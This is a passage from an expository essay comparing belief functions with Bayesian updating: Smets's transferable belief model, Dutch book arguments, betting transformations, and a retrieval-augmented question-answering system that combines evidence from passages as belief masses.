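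The attacker assigns a mass of 1/3 to {post 1, post 2} for soldier 1, 1/3 to all three posts for soldier 2, and 1/3 to {post 1} for soldier 3. His belief in post 1 is 1/3, because only soldier 3 is certain to be there. He then sees that post 2 is empty. Soldier 1's mass moves to {post 1} and soldier 2's to {post 1, post 3}, so the belief in post 1 rises to 2/3, while its plausibility remains 1.

A Bayesian might treat the possible written plans as equally likely. Soldier 1 has two options and soldier 2 has three, so there are six plans. With three soldiers to pick from, there are 18 equally likely cases. The empty post rules out five of them, three with soldier 1 on guard and two with soldier 2. The guard is at post 1 in 11 of the remaining 13 cases, a probability of 0.85.

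| Soldier picked | Chance before | Cases left, out of 6 | Bayesian probability after | Smets's mass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 3/13 = 0.23 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 6/13 = 0.46 | 1/3 |

The Bayesian's 0.85 lies between the belief and the plausibility, so the two answers about post 1 are compatible. The two methods disagree about which soldier the officer is likely to have picked. Smets reports Levi's objection that finding post 2 empty should change the chances of each soldier having been picked, because soldier 3 was certain to leave it empty and the others were not.

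Smets replies that nobody has built a probability function over the 18 cases, so it does not matter that fewer cases remain for soldier 1 than for soldier 2.

This is a fair answer to the figure of 11/13, which depends on treating the plans as equally likely, but it does not answer Levi's objection, which requires no probabilities for the plans. The soldiers have already written the plans down, and the officer's lottery has known chances, so one can take each plan in turn and condition the lottery on post 2 being empty.

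| Soldier 1 wrote | Soldier 2 wrote | Soldiers still possible | Chance of soldier 3 | Chance that the guard is at post 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | Post 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Post 1 | Post 2 | 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Post 1 | Post 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Post 2 | Post 1 | 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Post 2 | Post 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Post 2 | Post 3 | 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The chance that soldier 3 is the guard never falls, and it stays at 1/3 only if neither of the others wrote "post 2". In the last row, the chance that the guard is at post 1 is only 1/2, below the belief of 2/3. Before the attacker looked, his belief of 1/3 in post 1 was the lowest chance that any plan allowed. Afterwards the lowest chance is 1/2, which is also the lower bound from envelope conditioning. The attacker's only evidence is a lottery and three known habits, so it is hard to see what the 2/3 could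 measure other than a bound on chances, although Smets can say that he never meant belief as one.

Smets compares this case with another, in which post 2 is inaccessible and the soldiers know it before they write. Soldier 1 then has to write "post 1", and soldier 2 writes "post 1" or "post 3". This gives no information about whom the officer picked, so a Bayesian also leaves each soldier at 1/3. The probability of post 1 is at least 2/3, whatever soldier 2 prefers. The model gives post 1 a belief of 2/3 here too.

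Fagin and Halpern found that Dempster's answer to the prisoners puzzle suits a guard who names Carl whenever he can. Their finding also explains why the model gives the same number in both cases here. Dempster's answer suits soldiers who avoid post 2 whenever they can, and those are the soldiers who know it is inaccessible. An attacker who merely finds the post empty has no reason to think the soldiers were avoiding it.

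In the model, the two cases can still lead to different beliefs once the attacker learns more. Suppose the attacker learns that soldier 2 had decided not to write "post 3" if soldier 1 wrote "post 1". If post 2 was inaccessible, soldier 1 must have written "post 1", so soldier 2 also wrote "post 1" and the belief in post 1 becomes 1. If post 2 was only empty, soldier 1 may have written "post 2", and the belief stays at 2/3.

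### Minimal commitment and the order of evidence

The model can also be justified mathematically without using probabilities. Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, start from a principle of minimal commitment, under which no set should get more support than the evidence justifies. Suppose a detective wants to adopt a colleague's opinion but knows only that his belief is 0.3 in Peter's guilt and 0.5 in "John or Mary". Many belief functions fit those two numbers. Under the principle, she should put 0.3 on {Peter}, 0.5 on {John, Mary} and the remaining 0.2 on the whole frame, so that John and Mary get no individual support.

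Klawonn and Smets apply the principle to learning. They consider every update that moves fixed proportions of each set's mass to its subsets and gives the excluded answers a plausibility of 0. They prove that Dempster conditioning is the least committed of these updates, because it gives every proposition the highest plausibility that any of them allows.

The soldier example shows how much this result depends on how one measures commitment. The Bayesian revision, itself a permitted update, sends half of soldier 1's mass and a third of soldier 2's to the empty set, and divides the rest of soldier 2's mass equally between post 1 and post 3. Rescaling then gives post 1 its value of 11/13. Another permitted update sends all of soldier 1's mass to the empty set and all of soldier 2's to {post 1, post 3}. After rescaling, post 1 has a belief of 1/2 and a plausibility of 1, which seems less committed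 than a belief of 2/3.

The theorem ranks that update as more committed because it compares plausibilities before rescaling, and mass on the empty set lowers them. In effect, the theorem requires a justification only for taking weight away from soldier 1. Levi was asking for a justification for leaving it with him, so the theorem assumes the point in dispute.

In their other main result, Klawonn and Smets derive Dempster's rule of combination from the requirement that a new piece of evidence and a learned fact give the same result in either order. In the murder case, the detective heard the drunk witness first and then learned that the murderer was blond, which left 0.8 on {John} and 0.2 on {John, Mary}. If she learns about the hair first, all her mass is on {John, Mary}, and the witness's report has to divide it in the same way. The same reasoning works for every other set, so once we know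 what a report does to total ignorance, the requirement determines what it does to any other state of belief.

Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence is combined in, which is a good argument for it over Yager's rule and others whose results depend on the order. This is not an argument against Bayes' rule, which has the same property. Shafer, who doubts that order matters, thinks this shared feature looks more like "a curious accident" than a basic principle.

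### The broken circuit

Smets gives another example, one without a lottery. A piece of equipment has failed because exactly one of its circuits is broken. Type A circuits come from a good factory and are green. Type B circuits come from a worse factory and are white or pink. A technician has a belief of 0.4 that the broken circuit is type A and 0.6 that it is type B. On the frame of colours, she therefore assigns 0.4 to {green} and 0.6 to {white, pink}.

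A reliable sensor that can detect only whether a circuit is pink now reports that the broken circuit is not pink. The 0.6 on {white, pink} moves to {white}, and the belief in type A stays at 0.4. A Bayesian who had divided the 0.6 equally between white and pink gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.571 for type A.

The disagreement concerns what the technician learned about this particular circuit. If she had learned instead that the factory never painted any of its circuits pink, she would have been wrong about the colours, and a Bayesian would agree that the probability of type A should stay at 0.4.

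If the sensor's output had been "pink", the broken circuit would certainly have been type B, and the belief in type A would have dropped to 0. So on Smets's analysis, consulting the sensor can lower the belief in type A but cannot raise it. Bayesian updating does not allow this because the weighted average of the possible future probabilities always equals the present one, as in the prisoners puzzle.

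| Share of type B failures that are pink | Chance that the sensor says "pink" | Type A after "not pink" | Type A after "pink" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.471 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the technician keeps type A at 0.4 after "not pink", the average falls below 0.4 unless "pink" has zero probability. With the shares in the middle row, the average is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

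Smets replies that nobody selected the circuit at random. He accepts the Bayesian answer for a random draw, and says the model gives the same answer once it includes the draw. But here one circuit is broken, and the technician is trying to find out which. She had reasons for her belief of 0.4 in type A, and learning that the circuit is not pink gives her no reason to change it.

The reply is right that she may have no basis for the figure of 0.571. Without a figure for the share of pink circuits, she can't say how much the probability of type A should rise. But she doesn't need a random draw to see that it should rise. A type A circuit was certain to pass the sensor's test and a type B circuit might have failed it, so passing counts in favour of type A. Smets also treats failing the test as decisive, which is difficult to explain if passing it means nothing.

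Smets says that requiring the belief in type A to stay unchanged almost implies the mathematical form of Dempster conditioning, so the example is part of his argument for the rule as well as an illustration of it. His derivation therefore cannot persuade someone who thinks the belief should rise, because she rejects one of its premises.

### Shafer's analogies with games of chance

Shafer (1981), in *Constructive probability*, gave a different defence of belief functions, one that keeps probability. He starts from fair games of chance, such as repeated throws of a die, whose long-run frequencies everyone knows. In these games, the frequency of an outcome is also the fair rate for a bet on it and the rational degree of belief. Outside these games, people construct probabilities by comparing their evidence with a game. In later lecture slides, Shafer (2016) equates probability judgment with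 argument by analogy.

Bayesian theory compares the evidence to a game in which chance decides the answer to the question, while the theory of belief functions compares it to a game in which chance decides what the evidence means, as with the randomly coded messages. One should use whichever comparison is more convincing for the evidence at hand. Shafer says that Bayesian arguments are often valuable, and that his examples show only that belief-function arguments are sometimes better. He rejects the view that everyone has to use the Bayesian language, and his approach doesn't oblige anyone to use the language of belief functions.

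The comparison with games also gives the numbers a meaning. Shafer grants that belief functions can stand on their own as mathematics, as Smets wants, but says that anyone who applies them needs standard examples to measure evidence against. Without them, it is unclear why the technician's belief in type A should be 0.4 rather than 0.5. He points out that Smets sets beliefs equal to known frequencies but does not use those cases to justify the rules. Shafer treats even the rescaling in Dempster's rule as ordinary conditioning on the fact that the sender did not use a code that yields a contradiction.

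This defence covers fewer cases than Smets's. In one of Shafer's examples, Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so he has a belief of 0.9 that her statement is true. The earlier witnesses talked about other things, and only Betty's statement connects the 90% with the car. Shafer calls such a connection transitory. He thinks belief functions have only limited use when the connection is permanent, meaning that it holds every time the chance process runs.

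The soldiers' habits create a permanent connection between the lottery and the answer. The guard goes to post 1 whenever the officer picks soldier 3, so the lottery helps determine the answer. Shafer rejected Dempster conditioning in the prisoners puzzle because of a similar connection and the prison guard's biased choice of what to say. The attacker faces no such bias because he looks at a post himself. His problem should still be treated with bounds on probabilities, where the range from 1/2 to 1 is easier to defend than a belief of 2/3.

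The weak part of the approach is deciding whether an analogy fits. Shafer would like to state his requirement of unbiased information more precisely, but sees no obvious way to do so without specifying a chance process that selects the information. Specifying one would bring back the protocol whose absence caused the difficulty. Two people who disagree about an analogy may therefore have no way to settle it.

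### Belief as the probability of a proof

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop Bayesian networks, argues in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that a belief function calculates the probability of provability. In this interpretation, there are several logical theories, each a set of axioms with some probability of being the one that applies. The belief in a claim is the total probability of the theories from which the claim follows. Dempster's rule combines two sources by joining a theory from each and dropping the pairs whose theories contradict each other.

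On this reading, Smets's numbers for the soldier and circuit examples are both correct. Each soldier corresponds to a theory about where the guard is, and at first only soldier 3's theory proves that the guard is at post 1. Adding "post 2 is empty" as an axiom lets soldier 1's theory prove it too, so the belief rises from 1/3 to 2/3. In the circuit example, adding "not pink" does not let any other theory prove that the circuit is type A, so the belief stays at 0.4.

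Pearl doubts that belief functions give the numbers people want. Someone diagnosing a circuit normally asks how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the component must be faulty because there is no other explanation. Replacing parts based on the second probability could be a bad policy. He looked for cases in which the probability of a proof is the right quantity, and found one in planning a construction project. If each resource has some chance of becoming unavailable, the builder may well ask how likely it is that she will be forced to change the design. But a contradiction then means that nobody can meet the schedule, and because that could really happen, she cannot remove it by rescaling the probabilities. The only example he found that fits the whole method is someone asking, years after the project ended, how likely it is that a certain decision had been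 unavoidable.

Provability also causes trouble with general rules. Suppose hepatitis leads to a certain complication under a rule of strength 0.9, and cirrhosis leads to it under a rule of strength 0.7. A doctor knows that a patient has one of the two diseases but not which. Intuitively, the belief in the complication should be at least 0.7. But if the doctor encodes each rule as a separate belief function, as many expert systems did, proving the complication requires both rules, and the belief is only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Pearl concludes that belief functions are much better suited to particular items of evidence than to general knowledge.

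Pearl's best-known complaint concerns a close relative of the sure-thing principle that he calls the sandwich principle. Under this principle, your present belief in a claim should lie between the beliefs you would have if you learned that some fact was true and if you learned that it was false. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails. Neither side of the coin proves that Paul will win, so the belief in his winning is 0. If Paul learns which sandwich Mary made, one side of the coin would prove that he wins, so the belief becomes 1/2 whether the sandwich is ham or turkey. Yet Paul's chance of winning is 1/2 throughout. The example involves no rescaling, so rescaling cannot be the cause of the problem.

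The circuit barely satisfies this principle, because 0.4 is the top of the range from 0 to 0.4. It fails only the stricter requirement about averages.

Shafer finds the sandwich principle unconvincing as a general rule because it matters only to someone who knows that she will learn either the fact or its opposite. But he admits that it seems odd for such a person not to have already raised a belief that is bound to rise. Mary's offer to reveal the sandwich puts Paul in that position.

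Shafer also thinks Pearl's phrase is misleading for testimony, because listening to witnesses like Betty will not prove, 90% of the time, that a tree has fallen on his car. Most of them will talk about something else. He criticizes Pearl for assuming that the claim has a probability of its own. In Shafer's view, people turn to belief functions because they sometimes cannot construct that probability convincingly, not because they would rather know about proofs.

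Smets agreed that provability fits the definition of belief, but said that it did not justify the updating rule. He later gave a justification in his paper on Jeffrey's rule, which distinguishes conditioning on data from conditioning on the source. In the soldier example, if the attacker learns that post 2 is empty, he adds this to every theory and gets Dempster's 2/3. If he learns that the chosen soldier was bound to leave post 2 empty, he keeps only the theories that already prove it. Only soldier 3 remains, so the belief in post 1 is 1. Smets adds that the derivation does not cover every use of his model, because it assumes that each theory has a probability, which the model does not always provide.

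### Two views of belief

Halpern and Fagin (1990), in *Two Views of Belief*, argue that much of this dispute comes from confusing two interpretations of belief functions. A belief function can be a generalised probability, used when one knows the probabilities of only some events. The belief in a claim is then the highest known probability of any event that guarantees it. In the soldiers example, the attacker knows the chance of each soldier but not of each post. A belief function can also represent evidence, which turns one probability function into another. For example, under Dempster's rule, Fred's announcement multiplies the listener's odds on slippery streets by 5, whatever they were before.

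According to Halpern and Fagin, it makes sense to update a generalised probability when one learns a fact, and to combine two bodies of evidence with Dempster's rule. They argue that the problems earlier critics found come from treating a belief function as a generalised probability and then applying a rule meant for evidence. For the soldiers, Halpern and Fagin would advise envelope conditioning, which gives the range from 1/2 to 1.

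Smets, citing the same paper, makes a similar complaint about authors who read beliefs as bounds on probabilities and then carelessly use Dempster conditioning. But he accepts neither of the paper's two views for his own model. In the first, belief describes probabilities that exist but are only partly known, and in the second, evidence needs a probability function to act on.

In the circuit example, he refuses both and so gives up the sensor reading's support for type A. If the 0.4 and 0.6 are probabilities, perhaps from the two factories' failure records, the reading "not pink" raises the probability of type A if a type B failure has some chance of being pink. If they represent evidence, such as a half-legible entry in a repair log, the technician applies them to her prior for the three colours. With a prior of 1/2 for green and 1/4 each for white and pink, type A has a probability of 0.4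 before the sensor reading and 0.571 after it. It stays at 0.4 only if she has no probability for pink, even though she knows some circuits are pink.

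## Betting and the Dutch book argument

In the circuit example, the technician keeps type A at 0.4 after the sensor reports "not pink", while a Bayesian raises it to 0.571. A Bayesian can argue that this difference would cost the technician money. The argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts at prices she considers fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark in Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability".

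If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true, someone whose probability for the claim is 0.4 should be willing to buy or sell it for 40 cents. If her prices break the rules of probability, a set of bets can guarantee that she loses money. In the murder case, the drunk witness's report gave "a man" a belief of 0.8 and Mary a belief of 0. If the detective used these beliefs as prices, she would sell one ticket on each for a total of 80 cents. One of the tickets must pay $1, so she would lose 20 cents.

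### The argument for Bayes' rule

David Lewis extended the argument to belief revision, and Paul Teller published Lewis's extension in 1973. The extension requires a conditional ticket on A given B. If B is true, the ticket pays $1 if A is also true and nothing if A is false. If B is false, the seller refunds the price.

Let r be the price. Two ordinary tickets give the same payments: one that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and one that pays r if B is false. Together they cost P(A and B) + r(1 − P(B)). Setting this equal to r gives

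r = P(A and B) / P(B),

which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives A after B.

Now suppose someone plans to value A at a lower price, q, once she learns B. A bookmaker sells her the conditional ticket for r. If B turns out to be true, he buys a $1 ticket on A from her for q. The two tickets on A cancel out, and she has lost r − q. If B is false, she gets her money back. To make her lose in that case too, he also sells her, at the start, a ticket that pays r − q if B is true. Its fair price is P(B) × (r − q). It makes up her loss if B is true and pays nothing if B is false, so either way she is out of pocket by what it cost:

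loss = P(B) × (r − q).

If q is higher than r, the bookmaker reverses every bet. She is safe only if q equals r.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains that this works only against someone who follows a rule fixed in advance. If she decides how to revise her beliefs after hearing the news, the bookmaker does not know which bets to offer beforehand. The technician is not exempt, because Dempster conditioning is a fixed rule. She also has a protocol, since the sensor will report either "pink" or "not pink".

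### Belief and betting as two levels

Smets agrees that people should bet according to probabilities, but he denies that their beliefs must therefore be probabilities. He distinguishes a credal level, where a person holds beliefs as masses, from a pignistic level, where she makes decisions. The names come from the Latin *credo*, "I believe", and *pignus*, a wager. When she has to decide, she divides each mass equally among the answers in its set. The pignistic probability of an answer x is

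BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))),

where the sum runs over all sets A that contain x, and |A| is the number of answers in A. In the murder case, Peter and John each get 0.8/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.467, and Mary gets 0.067. These are close to the Bayesian figures of 0.474 and 0.053.

Smets defends the equal division with a story about buying a drink. Two friends will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy only one drink: coke, wine or beer. Suppose your evidence about the first friend assigns a mass of 0.4 to coke and 0.6 to {wine, beer}, and you know nothing about the second friend's tastes. You could work out the betting probabilities for each friend and average them, which gives coke (0.4 + 0.333)/2 = 0.367. Or you could average the masses first and then convert them to betting probabilities. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer, a condition he calls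 linearity.

Linearity nearly determines the formula. Any mass function is a weighted average of simpler ones that each put all their mass on a single set, so we only need to know how to bet in those simple cases. Smets adds that renaming the answers should change nothing, so the answers in the set get equal shares, and that impossible answers should get nothing. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (2013) extends the derivation to other ways of representing belief, including sets of probability functions.

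The shares depend on how one lists the answers. In another of Smets's examples, a guard at a power plant sees two alarms he has never heard of. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. He knows nothing else about either circuit, so he gives C1 a betting probability of 1/2 and D1 a betting probability of 1/3. On the next page he reads that C is in C1 exactly when D is in D1.

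The guard now has two betting probabilities for the same event. Smets accepts this because the guard's belief is 0 under both descriptions, and only the betting frame (the list of options that can take separate stakes) has changed. A Bayesian who started with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 would have to change one of them, and Smets asks which one and why.

But the guard faces the same question as soon as he has to act. Suppose C1 is dangerous, and shutting down the plant is worth the cost if the probability of danger is above 0.4. He would shut it down if he thought about circuit C and leave it running if he thought about circuit D. He could also buy a $1 ticket on C1 for 50 cents and then sell one on D1 for 33 cents, losing 17 cents for certain. Smets's definition of a betting frame prevents this loss if both tickets are on offer from the start, because D2 and D3 can then take separate stakes,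 which makes three options and prices each ticket at 33 cents. It does not prevent the loss if the guard buys the first ticket before the second is offered.

### A sure loss with the broken circuit

Before the sensor reading, the technician's pignistic probabilities are 0.4 for green (type A), 0.3 for white and 0.3 for pink. After the reading "not pink", they are 0.4 for green and 0.6 for white. At her initial prices, a ticket on type A conditional on "not pink" is worth 0.4/0.7, or 57.1 cents. After the reading, she will sell a ticket on type A for 40 cents.

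The difference is 17.1 cents, so the bookmaker also sells her a side bet that pays 17.1 cents if the sensor reports "not pink". She gives that report a probability of 0.7, so the bet costs 12 cents. The table shows her gain or loss in cents on each bet.

| Bet | "Pink" | "Not pink", type A | "Not pink", type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional ticket for 57.1 | 0 | +42.9 | −57.1 |
| Sells a ticket on type A for 40 after "not pink" | No bet | −60 | +40 |
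| Buys the side bet for 12 | −12 | +5.1 | +5.1 |
| Total | −12 | −12 | −12 |

Separating belief from betting does not prevent this loss. Her prices are ordinary probabilities both before and after the reading, so each set is consistent by itself. The loss arises because she gets the second set by moving masses and converting them again, instead of applying Bayes' rule to the first set.

### Whether she can avoid it

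Smets claimed in the title of a 1993 paper that no Dutch book can be built against the transferable belief model, even though it does not update by Bayes' rule. The publication list of IRIDIA, his laboratory in Brussels, describes the paper as solving the problem of making decisions with belief functions in changing circumstances. Smets (2013) says in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* that the paper examines what happens to the pignistic transformation in those circumstances.

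Snow argued the opposite in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1998). After the computer scientist Simon Parsons discussed Snow's result in a book, Smets wrote to tell him that the 1993 paper had already described and solved the problem.

The technician must decide whether a conditional ticket has to cost the same as the ordinary tickets that give the same payments. If it does, she has to pay 57.1 cents, and the bookmaker wins. If she disagrees, she can offer only 40 cents, because that is what a $1 ticket on type A will be worth to her after "not pink". The bets in the table then fail, but the bookmaker can win without a conditional ticket. He sells her a $1 ticket on type A for 40 cents and, for 12 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the circuit is pink. If the sensor reports "pink", she collects 40 cents on the second ticket.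 If it reports "not pink", he buys back the first for 40 cents. Either way, she spends 52 cents and receives 40.

A successful defence therefore has to change her ordinary prices as well. If she prices type A at 0.4 both before the reading and after "not pink", her sure loss is 0.4 times her price for pink, so she avoids it only if that price is zero. If she kept pink at 0.3, she would have to lower her price for type A before the reading to 0.28. But that price cannot fall below 0.4 in any betting frame, because the mass of 0.4 lies wholly on type A.

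She could bring her probability for pink close to zero by choosing an unusual frame. Smets cites Wilson's result that every probability function compatible with the masses comes from some betting frame. If she listed thousands of shades of white as separate options, pink's share would almost vanish, and so would the loss. But she would then sell a $1 ticket on pink for almost nothing, even though she knows that some type B circuits are pink.

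She could instead foresee the whole series of bets and refuse the first one. That would protect her money, but she would be turning down a ticket at a price that is fair by her own pignistic probabilities, whose only purpose in the model is to guide her decisions.

Smets's linearity argument also makes his position harder to defend. In the drinks story, it requires your current betting probability to equal the average of the betting probabilities you would have after learning who was coming. The same requirement would rule out the technician's prices, which average 0.28 rather than 0.4. Smets could reply that the friends toss a coin with known chances, whereas the 0.7 is only a betting figure. But the bookmaker only needs the technician to bet at that figure, which she is willing to do.

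### Betting on plausibility

Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, prefer a rival transformation that Frans Voorbraak proposed in 1989. It makes the probability of each answer proportional to its plausibility:

Pl_P(x) = Pl(x) / Σ Pl(y),

where the sum runs over all the answers. Bauer's tests of faster computing methods included the same formula under the name "Bayesian approximation".

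This method protects the technician from the bets in the table. Green, white and pink have plausibilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, which become probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. After "not pink", Bayes' rule gives type A a probability of 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, which is the price she will use. The two values always agree, because Dempster conditioning divides the plausibilities of all the remaining answers by the same number.

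This protection leaves her open to a different loss, because her probability for type A depends on how she lists the possibilities. It is 0.4 if she lists only the two types of circuit and 0.25 if she lists the three colours. A bookmaker could therefore sell her a ticket on type A for 40 cents, mention that type B circuits come in two colours, and buy the ticket back for 25 cents. She would lose 15 cents without learning anything about the broken circuit. Her pignistic probability for type A is 0.4 on both lists, but pignistic probabilities are not always so stable. In the example of the guard's alarms, both methods give 1/2 on one list and 1/3 on the other.

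Smets devised an example with 70 possible answers to show how much the two methods can differ. The evidence assigns 0.30 to answer 1, 0.01 to answer 2, and 0.69 to the set of answers 2 to 70.

| Answer | Pignistic probability | Plausibility | Normalised plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| Each of the other 68 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.014 |

Someone who can bet on only one answer should choose answer 1 by the pignistic method and answer 2 by the plausibility method. Cobb and Shenoy defend answer 2 by imagining many independent pieces of evidence exactly like this one. Dempster's rule does eventually give answer 2 nearly all the mass, but the pignistic method also favours answer 2 after only four such pieces, provided that one combines the masses before converting them to probabilities. The result for many pieces does not show that answer 2 is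 the better bet after the first. Someone using the plausibility method would sell a ticket that pays $1 if answer 1 is correct for less than a cent, despite a belief of 0.30 in that answer.

In another example, a mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose an assassin. On heads he picks the only woman, and on tails he picks one of two men by an unknown method. The plausibility method gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, so a gambler who used it repeatedly would lose money on bets about the woman, whose chance of being chosen is known to be 1/2. Cobb and Shenoy reply that a gambler using the pignistic method can lose money too, if the boss always prefers the same man. But that gambler loses because he doesn't know the boss's habits, whereas a gambler using the plausibility method ignores odds he does know.

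They mainly argue that a transformation should agree with Dempster's rule. Voorbraak proved that this one does, meaning that it gives the same answer whether we convert the reports before or after combining them. The pignistic method lacks this property. They illustrate this with 30 sensors that report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven of them work 99% of the time, and ten of these report "friend". The other 19 work 90% of the time, and 18 of these report "foe". Dempster's rule gives "friend" about 0.91, but converting each report to pignistic probabilities before multiplying gives "foe" about 0.92.

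Smets would not convert the reports so early, so he would also favour "friend". But a Bayesian who starts with an even prior and assumes that broken sensors guess at random would answer "foe". Her likelihood ratios are 199 for the better sensors and 19 for the others, the same as the pignistic odds. Dempster's rule in effect uses 100 and 10, as if a broken sensor had been certain to give the reading it gave. Agreement with Dempster's rule is therefore a poor test of a betting method unless one already has reason to accept that assumption.

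### Prices for buying only

Both transformations give the bettor one price at which she will either buy or sell. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, drop that requirement. They define the degree of belief in a claim as the highest price a person would pay for a $1 ticket on it. The claim's plausibility is then the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket. If a man says he is a child's father and there is no evidence either way, she would pay nothing for a ticket on his being the father or for one on his not being the father, and she would not sell either for less than $1. Such prices leave some choices unranked for lack of information. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, uses this feature to classify decision methods.

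Kerkvliet and Meester assume that a bettor accepts any bet certain to gain, that the size of the stakes makes no difference, and that if she accepts two bets separately, she also accepts them together. They show that these conditions already rule out a sure loss from bets made at one time. Her prices have to be probabilities only if she also buys and sells each bet at the same price. The usual Dutch book argument assumes that she does.

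With one further condition, the prices must form a belief function. If one bundle of tickets pays at least as much as another whatever the answer is, a Bayesian must value it at least as highly. Tickets on Peter and on John together pay the same as a ticket on "a man", so their prices must add up to its price. Kerkvliet and Meester's earlier *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) instead compares bundles by what the bettor might know, counting only the tickets she would then be sure will pay. If she knows only that the murderer was a man, the ticket on "a man" is sure to pay, but neither of the others is. She can therefore value it at 80 cents and the other two at nothing, as the drunk witness's report suggests.

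This approach also protects the technician from the bookmaker if she values each bet by its worst result within each focal set. For a conditional ticket at price x, the worst result in {white, pink}, which has mass 0.6, is white, because she then loses the price. The ticket is worth 0.4(1 − x) − 0.6x = 0.4 − x to her, so she will pay at most 40 cents, the amount she can sell it for after "not pink". She will pay nothing for a ticket on pink, since her belief in it is 0.

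Separate buying and selling prices do not always prevent a sure loss under Dempster conditioning. In the prisoners puzzle, Art's belief that he will die equals its plausibility both before and after the guard names someone, so he sells a ticket on his death and then buys it back at a loss. With envelope conditioning, his belief falls to 0, so he refuses to buy the ticket back. In general, someone who buys and sells at the bounds from envelope conditioning cannot suffer a sure loss, because every bet she accepts is fair or better under every probability function she started with.

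## Belief functions and Bayesian updating in AI systems

AI researchers took up belief functions in the early 1980s because they wanted programs that could absorb evidence one piece at a time. They had built expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and PROSPECTOR, which advised geologists on where to look for minerals. These systems stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a programmer could add or delete a rule without rewriting the others. Shafer thinks this modularity appealed because it resembled the flexible way humans acquire and use knowledge.

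A full Bayesian design is harder to extend. Suppose a program stores the probability of a fever given each disease, and a programmer adds the same figures for a cough. The program now needs the probability of both symptoms together given each disease, which it can't calculate from the separate figures without an assumption about independence. PROSPECTOR's designers settled for rules that were only partly Bayesian, and they restricted what a programmer could add. MYCIN's designers invented "certainty factors", and their rules for combining them turned out to be very similar to the rules for belief functions.

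Dempster's rule lets a program add or remove any item of evidence that is independent of the rest. Shafer warned that this makes belief functions only somewhat more modular, because someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

In 1985 he predicted that Bayesian designs would dominate in systems that people use repeatedly under nearly constant conditions, and that belief functions would do better where each use brings together an unusual mix of evidence from different areas of experience. He expected both to work only on narrow problems, since neither kind of program could design its own arguments as people do.

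### Turning passages into masses

Programs that answer questions from the web seem to fit Shafer's description of where belief functions would do well. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Each question has a new set of sources, which often disagree. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) adds a belief-function step between the search and the answer.

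Their system retrieves five passages. A small language model reads each one and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer. The system merges different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and the list that remains is the frame. With M candidates, a passage that gives answer j an evidence score of eⱼ has the masses

m({j}) = eⱼ / (M + Σe) and m(frame) = M / (M + Σe),

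where Σe is the passage's total score. An irrelevant passage scores zero for every answer, so all its mass goes to the frame.

Suppose a passage scores 8 for the first of two candidate answers and 0 for the second. Its masses are 8/10 = 0.8 on the first answer and 0.2 on the frame. If another passage supports the second answer just as strongly, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The combined result depends on where the system assigns this conflicting mass.

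| Treatment of the conflict | Mass on each answer | Uncommitted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.44 | 0.11 | Answers directly |
| 60% moved to the frame (default) | 0.29 | 0.42 | Describes the disagreement |
| All moved to the frame (Yager's rule) | 0.16 | 0.68 | Declines to answer |

The system chooses its response using only the uncommitted mass. It answers directly when that mass is below 0.35, describes the disagreement when it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and declines to answer when it is 0.65 or more. Dempster's rule looks bad here because the system ignores the tie between the two answers. A Bayesian with an even prior would give each answer 0.5 and have no uncommitted mass, but a program that checked the gap between the leading answers would detect the tie.

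Under the default setting, the order of the passages affects the result, as it does with Yager's rule. Suppose two passages support answer A and one supports B, each with mass 0.8. If the system reads them in the order A, A, B, it ends with 0.47 of the mass uncommitted and describes a disagreement. If it reads them in the order A, B, A, it ends with 0.22 uncommitted and simply answers A.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on the ambiguous part of CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, where the retrieved evidence is unreliable or contradictory. The strongest competing system was Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of the retrieved passages and takes corrective action if they look poor. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34.8% of the system's responses, compared with 45.3% of Corrective RAG's. The system acknowledged 51.2% of conflicts without overcommitting to one side,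 compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. On CRAG's ordinary questions, the two systems were about equally accurate.

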